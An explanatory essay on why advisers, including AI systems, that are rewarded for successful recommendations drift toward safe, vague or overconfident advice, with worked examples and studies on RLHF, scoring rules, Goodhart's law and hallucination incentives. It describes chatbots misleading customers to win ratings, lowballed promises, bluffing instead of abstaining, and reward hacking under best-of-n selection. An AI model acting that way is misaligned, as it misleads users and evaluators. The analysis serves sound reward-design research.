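# Why advisers rewarded for successful recommendations prefer safe advice to valuable advice

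## What it means to reward an adviser for success

An adviser recommends an action to a user, who decides whether to take it and is affected by the result. The adviser can be a person, such as a financial consultant, or an AI system, such as a shopping chatbot. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), the adviser is a language model whose text goes into the prompt of a second language model, which can follow or ignore it. The evaluator is whoever sets and gives the adviser's reward. A person's reward may be a fee or a bonus, while an AI system's reward is a number that training uses to make some outputs more likely and others less likely.

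A match reward is a simple scheme that gives the adviser 1 if the outcome it recommended or promised occurs, and 0 if it does not. The adviser's success rate is the share of its scored recommendations that earn the reward. The scheme is easy to run because the evaluator only has to check what happened, but it measures how often advice comes true, not how much the advice was worth. An adviser can raise its success rate by learning more about the world or by shifting towards confirmable advice, meaning advice whose promised outcome is very likely to follow, whether or not that outcome does the user much good.

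### Why evaluators turn to outcomes

An evaluator could instead judge the advice by reading it, but often doesn't know enough to do this well. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of research ideas from published papers and asked which idea in each pair had performed better in experiments. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs, with five researchers to a pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Even the best researcher on each topic, selected afterwards using the same pairs, reached only 60.0%. The pairs were few and deliberately difficult, so these results don't measure expert judgment in general. Still, a language model trained on the recorded results of 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% of the 45 right, so some foresight was possible, and the model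 learned it from outcomes.

Judgments made in advance can also be systematically biased. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned research idea written by either another expert or a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after execution. The scores of the machine-written ideas fell significantly more on every measure (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality), and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many of them. An adviser trained on the scores given before execution would presumably have learned to write proposals that look good before anyone tries them.

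Breaking advice into steps and grading each one has two problems, according to Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*. Human labels for individual steps are expensive, and automatic labels are noisy and can be expensive too. A step may also have no clear grade, because an action that looks unproductive may be how an agent finds out what it needs to know. Their method, Caddie, uses the outcome of the task instead. At a random point in an agent's attempt, the adviser writes 16 alternative pieces of advice. The agent, whose parameters stay fixed, continues once from each, and the adviser is rewarded for each continuation that ends in success. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require evidence from several passages, a small agent succeeded 21.6% of the time alone, 23.3% with the untrained adviser and 46.9% with the trained one.

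*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained advisers in a similar way. For one task, tax calculations, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The advised model scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with an untrained adviser, and 76.8% with an adviser trained on outcomes. The test had only 25 cases, but the results suggest that advice from a competent language model can be worse than none, and that the harm shows up in the outcome.

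Neither result shows that a match reward is safe in general, because in both systems someone other than the adviser sets the goal. The adviser cannot swap a hard tax return for an easy one, so the only way to succeed more often is to help more. The problem arises when the adviser's recommendation itself determines what counts as success, as when a business consultant can recommend anything from a routine renewal to a new product.

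### Feedback after the consequences

A reward can depend on outcomes in ways other than through a match. The best-developed example for AI advisers starts from a fault in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A user who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of the conversation has not yet received the product. The rating therefore rests on a prediction that the chatbot has just spent the conversation influencing. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a chatbot for raising expectations, including false ones.

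Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating until the evaluator has seen what the advice led to. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical, so a language model simulates them. The team built three settings: a marketplace, restaurant recommendation and advice on online courses. In each, the chatbot sees three options, each with a price and eight features. The simulated customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't see the features. After the customer talks to the chatbot and picks an option or none, the simulation reveals information about the result, such as whether the television really has 8K. A simulated judge then compares the service with that of a rival conversation, and these comparisons are used to train the chatbot.

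Liang and colleagues checked the result against a measure they call true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the customer's requirement. If the purchase meets the requirement, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best deal scores 1. In the marketplace, one model trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71 because most customers bought something that failed their requirement. The same model trained with hindsight had a lower satisfaction of 0.41 but a higher true utility of +0.18.

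The simulation need not be very accurate for this to work. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works because the chatbot's sales talk cannot alter the simulated result. When they replaced the large simulating model with the chatbot's own, weaker model, true utility was still positive, at +0.12.

A study with 200 human participants in the marketplace setting gave the same picture:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
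|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they saw the result, participants could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. This is strong evidence for asking people to judge advice after they know the result, at least when a single purchase has a single, quick result. Liang and colleagues expect that longer chains of cause and effect will need a more elaborate simulation.

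The hindsight rating, however, rewards the user's satisfaction with the result, whereas a match reward depends on whether the promised event occurs. If a chatbot promises a 4K television and the buyer receives one, the match reward is 1 even if the buyer needed 8K and sends it back. Satisfaction also differs from value. In the human study, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, but participants who bought nothing learned nothing further. A bad purchase could therefore lower the later rating, but participants did not find out when they had passed up a good one, so the rating could miss the harm from overcautious advice.

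### Match reward, value reward and forecast score

Suppose the adviser recommends an action, and the promised outcome follows with probability p. The user gains g if it does and receives f if it does not, where f is negative for a loss. The expected match reward is simply

p.

A value reward is proportional to how good the outcome is for the user. Leaving aside the constant of proportion, its expected size is

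p × g + (1 − p) × f.

Only the second expression includes the gain g and the failure result f. Under a match reward, two recommendations with the same p earn the same, whether success brings the user ten dollars or ten million. A value reward accounts for this difference, but it requires the evaluator to put a number on each outcome. Neither expression subtracts what would have happened without the advice, so neither isolates uplift, the rise in an outcome's probability that the recommendation causes.

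A forecast score rewards something else, the accuracy of a stated probability. The adviser reports a probability q that an event will happen, and the evaluator then records y = 1 if it happens and y = 0 if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with first posing, in 1950, the problem of a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Brier's answer was the squared error:

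Brier score = (q − y)².

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −log q if the event happens, and −log(1 − q) if it does not.

Both are penalties, so lower is better, and an evaluator who wants a reward reverses the sign. Both are proper scoring rules: the forecaster does best on average by reporting its true belief. They are in fact strictly proper, which means that any other report does worse on average. With a true belief of p, the reasons are short:

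- **Brier:** the expected penalty equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and only the first term depends on the report, so it is smallest at q = p.
- **Logarithmic:** the expected penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), whose slope is zero only at q = p, where it reaches its minimum.

A forecaster who believes that rain has a probability of 0.7 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21 if she reports this honestly, and 0.30 if she reports either 1 or 0.4. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty more heavily, because a forecaster who reports 1 and is wrong receives an infinite penalty.

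Developers now train language models on such scores. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with the negative Brier score on questions about real events and cut its average Brier score on one set of test questions from 0.731 to 0.626. They also found that training can favour a report other than the honest one even when the scoring rule is proper. This can happen because a common training algorithm divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group, and that spread can differ between outcomes. The model's forecasts improved when Ye and colleagues left the division out. Properness also covers only the report, and it can fail the user when the adviser's forecasts determine which action the user takes.

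### How a success rate stops measuring good advice

A success rate is often a sensible measure at first, because among advisers who tackle the same problems, the better informed will usually be right more often. Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen next: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested a precise version of this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simple agents on an imperfect proxy for the true reward. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the agents optimised the proxy harder, so the pattern was common but not inevitable. Because the environments were small and artificial, with randomly drawn rewards, the percentage can't be used to estimate how often advisers go wrong.

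An adviser trained on a match reward makes outright mistakes early on, and removing them raises both its success rate and the value of its advice. The turning point comes once the easy mistakes are gone, when the simplest way left to succeed more often may be to recommend easier things. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot locate such a turning point in advance. Their larger conclusion, that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, rests on further premises about loss of control. The narrower claim is reason enough for an evaluator to keep measuring value separately, since the success rate will go on rising after it diverges from value.

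An adviser can come to prefer safe advice without intending to protect its record. Suppose a training procedure draws 16 pieces of advice for the same user. Eight are cautious and come true with probability 0.9, and eight are ambitious and come true with probability 0.4. Each piece earns a match reward of 1 if it comes true and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of how much it would be worth to the user. The average reward is 0.65 per piece. The procedure subtracts this average from each reward, so a success scores +0.35 and a failure −0.65. Cautious advice then averages +0.25 and ambitious advice −0.25. The procedure makes cautious advice more probable and ambitious advice less probable, then draws again and repeats.

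*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes reinforcement learning as giving more influence to patterns of computation inside a model when the behaviour they produce leads to reward. Such a pattern may be a habit that fires in certain contexts, with no representation of the reward. So even if an auditor finds no sign that an adviser is trying to look successful, the adviser may still be biased towards confirmable advice. Selection doesn't guarantee this bias, though, because how far an adviser drifts also depends on the habits it had before training and on how long the training lasts.

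The question here is which advice a reward leads the adviser to pick. Whether the adviser would also act on the world to make its advice succeed is a separate question. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar question for forecasters whose predictions can influence the events they predict.

### A running example

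A shop owner asks an adviser what to do next year, and the adviser can recommend one of three options. The last column gives the probability that the same successful outcome would have occurred if the adviser had recommended nothing.

| Option | Result if it succeeds | Result if it fails | Probability of success if recommended | Probability of success without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the present plan | Saves $1,000 | No cost | 0.98 | 0.95 |
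| B: renegotiate a contract | Gains $10,000 | No cost | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C: launch a product | Gains $60,000 | Loses $5,000 | 0.35 | 0 |

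## How a success-rate reward ranks good and bad advice

A designer can test a reward before training anything. List the options the adviser could recommend, work out the expected reward and the expected value to the user for each, and see whether the two orders agree. For the shop owner's three options, they are exact opposites:

| Option | Expected match reward | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
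| A: keep the present plan | 0.98 | 0.98 × $1,000 = $980 |
| B: renegotiate a contract | 0.80 | 0.80 × $10,000 = $8,000 |
| C: launch a product | 0.35 | 0.35 × $60,000 − 0.65 × $5,000 = $17,750 |

An adviser that maximises its success rate recommends the present plan, which leaves the owner $16,770 worse off on average than the launch would. (This assumes that the owner cares only about average money and can afford to lose $5,000.)

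The launch has a higher expected value than the other two options whenever its chance of success is above 0.20, but it earns the highest match reward only when that chance is above 0.98. Few product launches are that certain, so the match reward favors the wrong option in nearly every case where a launch of this size is worth recommending. It also gives the adviser no reason to research the launch further. If research raised the chance of success from 0.35 to 0.60, the launch would be worth $34,000 to the owner, but option A would still earn the adviser more.

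*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on paying for advice given in ordinary language, describes a score that passes this test by construction. The evaluator waits until the state of the world is known, then scores the adviser by the recommended action's value to the user in that state. The adviser therefore does best by recommending the action with the highest expected value. But the evaluator needs a record of events that the advice did not affect, and often sees only the result of the action the user took.

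### When a match reward gets the order right

Suppose that every option aims at the same outcome, so that the gain g from success and the result f of failure are the same whichever option the user takes. The expected value set out earlier then equals

f + p × (g − f).

Since g is larger than f, the option with the highest success probability p also has the highest expected value. The evaluator doesn't need to know g or f. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied experts whose forecasts decide which action someone takes. They note that a lump sum paid on success is enough in this case, although paying for honest forecasts is much harder.

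The tax-calculation adviser described earlier meets the condition, because the goal is a correct answer whatever the adviser recommends. A doctor choosing between two drugs for one infection meets it only if the drugs have the same costs and side effects. If one drug cures slightly more patients but damages the kidneys, a cure with that drug is worth less than a cure with the other, even though the evaluator records both as "cured".

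### Different yardsticks and different prizes

The shop owner's options break the condition in two ways. Success is a different event for each option, since 0.98 is the chance of saving $1,000 and 0.35 is the chance of gaining $60,000. The amounts also differ greatly.

DQN, an AI system that learned to play many Atari games, ignored how large its big rewards were. It clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same training settings would work for all the games. This changes nothing in Pong, where the rewards already lie in that range, but in Ms. Pac-Man eating a ghost can bring 1,600 points, which DQN counted as 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain that such an agent learns to maximise how often it is rewarded rather than its total reward. They call this a good heuristic in Atari that does not carry over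 to other domains. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly says that clipping can work well when the frequency of rewards is a good proxy for the true objective, and can produce inferior behaviour when it isn't.

A designer who chose a 0-or-1 reward mainly to keep training stable could instead use van Hasselt and colleagues' method. It shifts and rescales the learning targets as training proceeds, and adjusts the network so that its existing predictions stay the same. Large and small rewards keep their relative sizes, and overall performance in the Atari games did not suffer.

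The mismatch between success criteria looks easier to fix. The evaluator can choose one target in advance and hold every option to it. For the shop owner, though, the choice of target then decides the answer:

| Target for the owner's gain | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least $1,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.35 | A |
| At least $5,000 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.35 | B |
| At least $20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | C |

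In *Utility-Probability Duality*, Abbas and Matheson describe the same problem in companies. A manager who earns a bonus for reaching a target will choose the option most likely to reach it, which is often not the one that maximises the employer's expected utility.

A match reward leads to timid advice when easy successes are available. Setting targets high, as the last row of the table might suggest, removes the easy successes but can lead to reckless advice. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) shows that an investor who cares only about the chance of reaching a fixed sum follows what is essentially an all-or-nothing strategy. Only reaching the target counts, so the investor gives up money above and below it to improve the odds. Suppose the shop owner had a fourth option that gains $20,000 with probability 0.40 and otherwise loses $100,000. With a target of $20,000,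 a match reward ranks this option above the product launch, 0.40 to 0.35, although it loses the owner $52,000 on average.

A random target can correct the ranking. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) sets out the underlying result that the probability of reaching an independent random target equals an expected utility, with the target's cumulative distribution as the utility function. If every target in a range is equally likely, that function is a straight line over the range, so the chance of success rises linearly with expected value. Suppose that, after receiving the advice, the evaluator draws a target at random between −$5,000 and $60,000 and pays 1 if the owner's result reaches it. Options A, B and C then have expected rewards of 0.092, 0.20 and 0.35, which ranks them correctly.

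The range of random targets has to cover the worst possible loss, because all results below the range count alike. The adviser must also not know the target beforehand. An evaluator who can measure the result in dollars might as well pay in proportion to it, which gives the same ranking without the noise from drawing a random target. So the random target is mostly useful where the reward has to be 0 or 1 for some other reason.

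### When the adviser sets its own target

Things get worse if the adviser also chooses what to promise. Suppose that the gain from a plan is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100,000, and that the adviser promises "at least t". The expected match reward is the probability that the gain reaches t:

1 − t/100,000.

Promising $50,000 earns the adviser an average reward of 0.50, and promising $1,000 earns 0.99. The average reward is highest as the promised amount t approaches 0, where the user learns nothing from the promise. The plan is the same in each case, so lowering the promise raises the adviser's success rate without helping anyone.

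Companies have long had this problem. Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that when pay depends on meeting a budget or target, superiors and subordinates both lie while drawing up the budget, which deprives the organisation of the unbiased information it needs to coordinate its parts. In an earlier article, quoted in the finance magazine *CFO*, Jensen said such bonuses encourage managers to lie and cheat, "low-balling targets and inflating results".

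An obvious repair is to pay the adviser t, not 1, when the promise comes true. The expected payment is then

t × (1 − t/100,000).

The slope of the expected payment, 1 − t/50,000, is zero at t = 50,000, so the best promise rises from $0 to $50,000 and earns $25,000 on average. This is an improvement, but the payment still doesn't reflect most of what the evaluator could learn from the result. With a promise of $50,000, a gain of $100,000 pays the same as a gain of $50,000, and a gain of $49,999 pays the same as no gain.

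That loss of information affects which plan the adviser recommends. Suppose a rival plan is certain to gain $26,000. The adviser can promise that amount and receive all of it, more than the $25,000 it expects from the uncertain plan. It therefore recommends the more predictable plan, and the user gives up nearly half of the $50,000 that the uncertain plan would gain on average.

The best promise can also be lower than the gain the user should expect. If the gain were equally likely to fall anywhere between $50,000 and $100,000, the average gain would be $75,000, but the best promise would still be $50,000.

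The evaluator could take target-setting away from the adviser, but someone would then have to keep the targets up to date. In an example from Abbas and Matheson, a project manager has an 85% chance of reaching a revenue target of $3 million, then discovers a better alternative that makes reaching it almost certain. If the target stayed at $3 million, the manager would have little reason to try for the upper end of the new forecast. Abbas and Matheson calculate a new target of $4.1 million, which the manager has a 95% chance of meeting.

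Abbas and Matheson's method gives each option its own target, which is the sum that the option will exceed with a probability equal to its expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent is then most likely to succeed by choosing the employer's best option. To calculate these targets, however, the employer needs to know every possible result of each option and its probability, and Abbas and Matheson assume that the employer and agent agree on these. An AI adviser often supplies this information itself. If it can make its targets easier by understating an option's prospects, the reward can again favor an option that is not the employer's best.

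Jensen's own remedy is a purely linear bonus with no targets, which, as Management And Accounting Web summarises it, rewards people for what they do, regardless of what they said they could do. An adviser who receives a fixed share of the actual gain would prefer the uncertain plan to the certain $26,000. It would gain nothing from making a low promise or an accurate one, so an evaluator who also wants good forecasts has to reward those separately.

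### Advice can be confirmable and dangerous

Suppose the shop owner could sign a supply contract that saves $1,000 with probability 0.99 and causes a loss of $500,000 with probability 0.01. Its expected match reward is 0.99, higher than that of any other option in the example, but the rare loss is so large that the contract's expected value is −$4,010.

Banks met the same problem with value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only in a small share of cases, such as the worst 5%. In *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori compare two portfolios of €1,000 that both have a value-at-risk of €100. They are equally risky by this measure, even though one loses exactly €100 in each of its worst cases and the other loses at least €100 in those cases, with no upper limit.

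Optimising under such a measure can make the rare losses larger. *Comparison of various risk measures for an optimal portfolio* (2019) works out the best strategy for a manager who may end up below a threshold with a probability of at most 6%. The strategy uses the whole 6% on outcomes at least 36% below the threshold, and large losses are more likely than for a manager with no limit. The limit restricts how often results fall below the threshold, but not how far. A match reward has the same flaw, because it also ignores the size of a failure.

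Foster and Young (2007) show in *The Hedge Fund Game* how someone with no skill could build an excellent record this way. Their fictional manager, Oz, starts a fund with $100 million. Each year he sells contracts that pay out a fixed sum if an event with a 10% chance occurs, and puts the investors' money and the proceeds into Treasury bills yielding 4%. There is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen and the fund grows by about 15.5% before fees. Otherwise the buyers collect, and the investors keep about $4.5 million of their $100 million. On average, the fund does about as well before fees as Treasury bills alone. Yet Oz has a 59% chance of five good years in a row, and his expected earnings over that period exceed $19 million.

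Foster and Young doubt that real managers use such a transparent strategy, but they think more sophisticated versions probably exist. A manager can use the strategy without bad intentions. Managers who wrongly believe they are skilled have the same incentive, and so does an AI adviser whose training favours whatever succeeds most often.

Even an evaluator who measures value instead of success may not detect a risk of disaster in time. If each of 100 separate recommendations carries a 1% risk of disaster, there is a 37% chance that no disaster occurs and the average value in the record looks fine. Delaying the reward may not be enough. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that postponing bonuses and making managers return past pay will not end the gaming unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. The equivalent for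 advice is to examine what could go wrong with each recommendation, including those that succeeded.

### Why stronger optimisation makes it worse

Goodhart's law covers several different faults, and they call for different repairs. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- **Regressional:** the measure is the goal plus some error, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors.
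- **Extremal:** choosing extreme scores leads to cases where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with its own goals, exploits the measure.

A match reward suffers mainly from the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Once the plain mistakes are gone, a success probability near 1 no longer indicates better advice, because the easiest way to reach it is to promise very little or to accept a rare disaster. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a "non-causal cobra effect", because the evaluator's incentive leads the adviser to look for such advice. The name comes from the story that a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A promise of "at least $0" is instead what they call metric manipulation, because the adviser alters the measure directly and leaves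 the goal untouched.

The distinction matters because better data can reduce regressional error, but better data on success probabilities would not fix the match reward. In the shop owner's case those probabilities are exactly right, and the ranking is still reversed. Even where regressional error remains, the highest score can still be the best bet. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* notes that this holds when measure and goal follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds only a weak effect when the gap between measure and goal is normally distributed. If extreme gaps are common enough, however, the highest scores go with worse results.

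*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose objective includes only some of the things a person cares about, in a world where more of one thing means less of another. If the agent's optimisation converges, everything left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could still give up a little of it to get more of what the objective includes. A match reward leaves out the size of the gain, so there is reason to expect an adviser to sacrifice it. The argument depends on the trade-off, so it would not apply to an adviser whose most certain options were also its most valuable.

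A short calculation shows the effect of searching harder. The adviser generates n candidate recommendations and gives the user the one with the highest success probability p. This is best-of-n sampling, which developers also use to choose among a language model's answers. Assume that p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, that success gains the user $100,000 × (1 − p), so that surer things bring less, and that failure costs $20,000. A candidate's expected value in dollars is then

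−20,000 + 120,000p − 100,000p².

For the best of n candidates, the average of p is n/(n + 1) and the average of p² is n/(n + 2). Putting these in gives an average value of

40,000 × (2n − 1) / ((n + 1)(n + 2)).

| Candidates | Average success rate | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | $6,667 |
| 2 | 0.67 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 0.80 | $9,333 |
| 10 | 0.91 | $5,758 |
| 100 | 0.99 | $773 |

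A little selection for success increases the value of the advice, because it removes the proposals most likely to fail. With more selection, the success rate keeps rising but the value falls. The best recommendation has a 0.60 probability of success and is worth $16,000, but an adviser that searches 100 candidates will almost never give it.

In this version, the overoptimised adviser is useless but not harmful. It becomes harmful if one candidate in every hundred, on average, is the supply contract with its 0.01 chance of a $500,000 loss. An adviser that draws a single candidate then recommends the contract 1% of the time, while one that picks the best of 100 recommends it about 24% of the time, and its advice loses the user about $530 on average.

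The early improvement isn't guaranteed either. If failure costs nothing in the original version, the average value is $16,667 with one or two candidates and falls as more are added. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four patterns that can follow as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, improvement then decline, decline then improvement, and immediate decline. The calculation here borrows that paper's assumption that scores are evenly spread. The pattern depends on how value varies with the score, so a designer can't assume that a small amount of optimisation is safe.

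Language models show this rise and fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used best-of-n sampling on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, with a learned reward model choosing among the answers. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. It fell because the reward model had mistaken preferences, such as for certain kinds of formatting, whereas a match reward can mislead even when it measures success perfectly. The experiment therefore supports the general pattern but can't show how soon an adviser would reach the turning point.

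Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds how much selection to allow before true quality starts to fall. It needs a set of outputs scored on both true quality and the proxy. To use it on an adviser, an evaluator would have to estimate how much a sample of the adviser's recommendations was worth to users. An evaluator who can do that could also start rewarding the adviser for value.

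## What happens to honest uncertainty

An adviser has to tell the user what to do and how likely it is to work. Suppose it recommends the product launch, which succeeds with probability 0.35. It could say "this has a 35% chance and is worth trying" or "this will work". Under a match reward, the adviser earns 0.35 on average either way.

Honesty can even lower the reward if the adviser is scored only when the owner follows its advice. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner would act on the confident promise nine times in ten and on the honest estimate six times in ten. The adviser would then earn an average of 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 for the promise and 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 for the estimate. How much doubt discourages users will vary, but a match reward doesn't compensate the adviser when doubt makes them less likely to follow its advice. Yet the owner needs the honest figure, because an owner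 who would have to close after losing $5,000 might accept the launch at 95% but should probably refuse it at 35%.

### Advice that almost any outcome confirms

An adviser can also hide its doubt by being vague. For example, "Launching the product should strengthen your position" doesn't specify a sum or a date. The advice looks right if the product sells. Even if it doesn't sell, an evaluator may count what the owner learned about the market as a stronger position.

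Let a be the probability that the evaluator marks the advice as confirmed after a success, and b the probability that the evaluator does so after a failure. The expected match reward is then

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

A precise promise has a = 1 and b = 0, so it earns p. If vague wording raises b to 0.9, the launch earns 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.935, more than the 0.80 that a precise promise about renegotiating the contract would earn. The low promises described earlier have a similar effect, but the owner can see how little they offer, whereas vague advice can sound ambitious. One test is to ask someone, before the result is known, to write down which results would count against the advice. If they can't think of a likely one, b is close to 1.

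With exam-style questions, a 0-or-1 reward tends to produce too much detail instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a date. A model that can narrow the date only to autumn could honestly answer "sometime in autumn", but a grader who wants the exact day gives no credit for that. Naming an autumn day at random scores better on average because it is right about 1% of the time. So a 0-or-1 reward encourages specific bluffs when the evaluator decides what counts as an answer, and vagueness when the adviser decides. Fixing the event and the date in advance removes the vagueness, but the evaluator then has to deal with guessing.

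### Two ways to count silence

Sometimes an honest adviser will recommend nothing. The evaluator then has to decide how to count the case, and both obvious choices cause problems.

If silence scores 0, the adviser should always recommend something, because even an option with a 1% chance of success earns 0.01 on average. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever a model believes about the right answer, "I don't know" is never its best response to a grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer containing invented facts.

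Kalai and colleagues argue that this incentive is why language models keep inventing plausible facts, since developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores. The proof shows that the incentive exists, but not how many of these errors it explains. Their own analysis shows that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would produce such errors even if the text contained none.

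The other choice is to leave silence out of the denominator, so that the success rate covers only the cases in which the adviser spoke. Suppose an adviser has ten clients. Two have an option that would succeed with probability 0.95, and the other eight have one that would succeed with probability 0.60. Advising everyone brings 6.7 successes on average, a rate of 0.67. Advising only the two easy clients brings 1.9 successes, but the rate rises to 0.95. The adviser has improved its record by forgoing 4.8 expected successes. (The clients lose less than this if some of them would have succeeded anyway.)

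Dropping any client whose chance of success is below the current average raises that average. If all ten clients had different chances, the adviser would get the highest success rate by advising only the one with the best chance.

The two methods can also rank the same models in opposite orders. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI’s New Research Blames Industry Benchmarks for AI Hallucinations* reports OpenAI's results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows follow from the first three:

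| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Success rate if silence counts as failure | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Success rate if silence is left out | 0.46 | 0.24 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher by the first method, despite giving nearly three times as many wrong answers. The second method gives the more careful model a higher score, but it would give a still higher score to a model that answered one question correctly and declined all the rest. An auditor should therefore ask how often an adviser was right, was wrong and declined to answer, because no single rate shows all three.

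### A penalty for being wrong

The usual repair is to keep silence at 0 and charge for errors. If a success earns 1 and a failure costs k, advice with success probability p earns on average

p − k × (1 − p).

This is above 0 only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make speaking worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the evaluator sets k/(1 + k) equal to t and solves for the penalty:

k = t/(1 − t).

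A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs 9. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at 0.67.)

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess freely when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high. They tested this in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. On SimpleQA the safeguard reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty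 tested, from 0 to 9. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

Those negative scores suggest that any penalty works only if the adviser knows its own chances of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They selected the contracts so that each model could complete about half. Accepting all or none would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect judgment would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

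Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after repeated failures, but chose roughly rationally given those estimates. With experience, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and made almost no profit. If an adviser recommends too often despite a penalty, the evaluator should check its confidence estimates before raising the penalty.

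The training method can also cancel the penalty. An earlier attempt to train one model to follow many thresholds barely changed the model's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to dividing each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, a step that also distorted forecasts in *AlphaBet*.

In a group with 12 right answers and 4 wrong ones, each wrong answer counts as −1.73 after the division, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. If the procedure only subtracts the group's average, a wrong answer counts as −1.5 with a penalty of 1 and −7.5 with a penalty of 9, so the model can learn the difference. He and colleagues left the division out and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where very large penalties would otherwise dominate training.

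Averaged over eight benchmarks, their model declined about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that, out of 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 26 to 10 and right answers from about 55 to 41. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

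For advice, the threshold depends on the stakes. If the alternative is gaining nothing, the product launch is worth trying when 60,000 × p is greater than 5,000 × (1 − p), which is true for any p above 0.077. The matching penalty is the loss divided by the gain, or 1/12. A threshold of 0.5, borrowed from a factual benchmark, would keep the adviser from recommending an option worth $17,750 on average. For the supply contract that saves $1,000 and occasionally loses $500,000, the right penalty is 500 and the threshold is 0.998. The contract's chance of success is only 0.99, so the adviser correctly doesn't recommend it.

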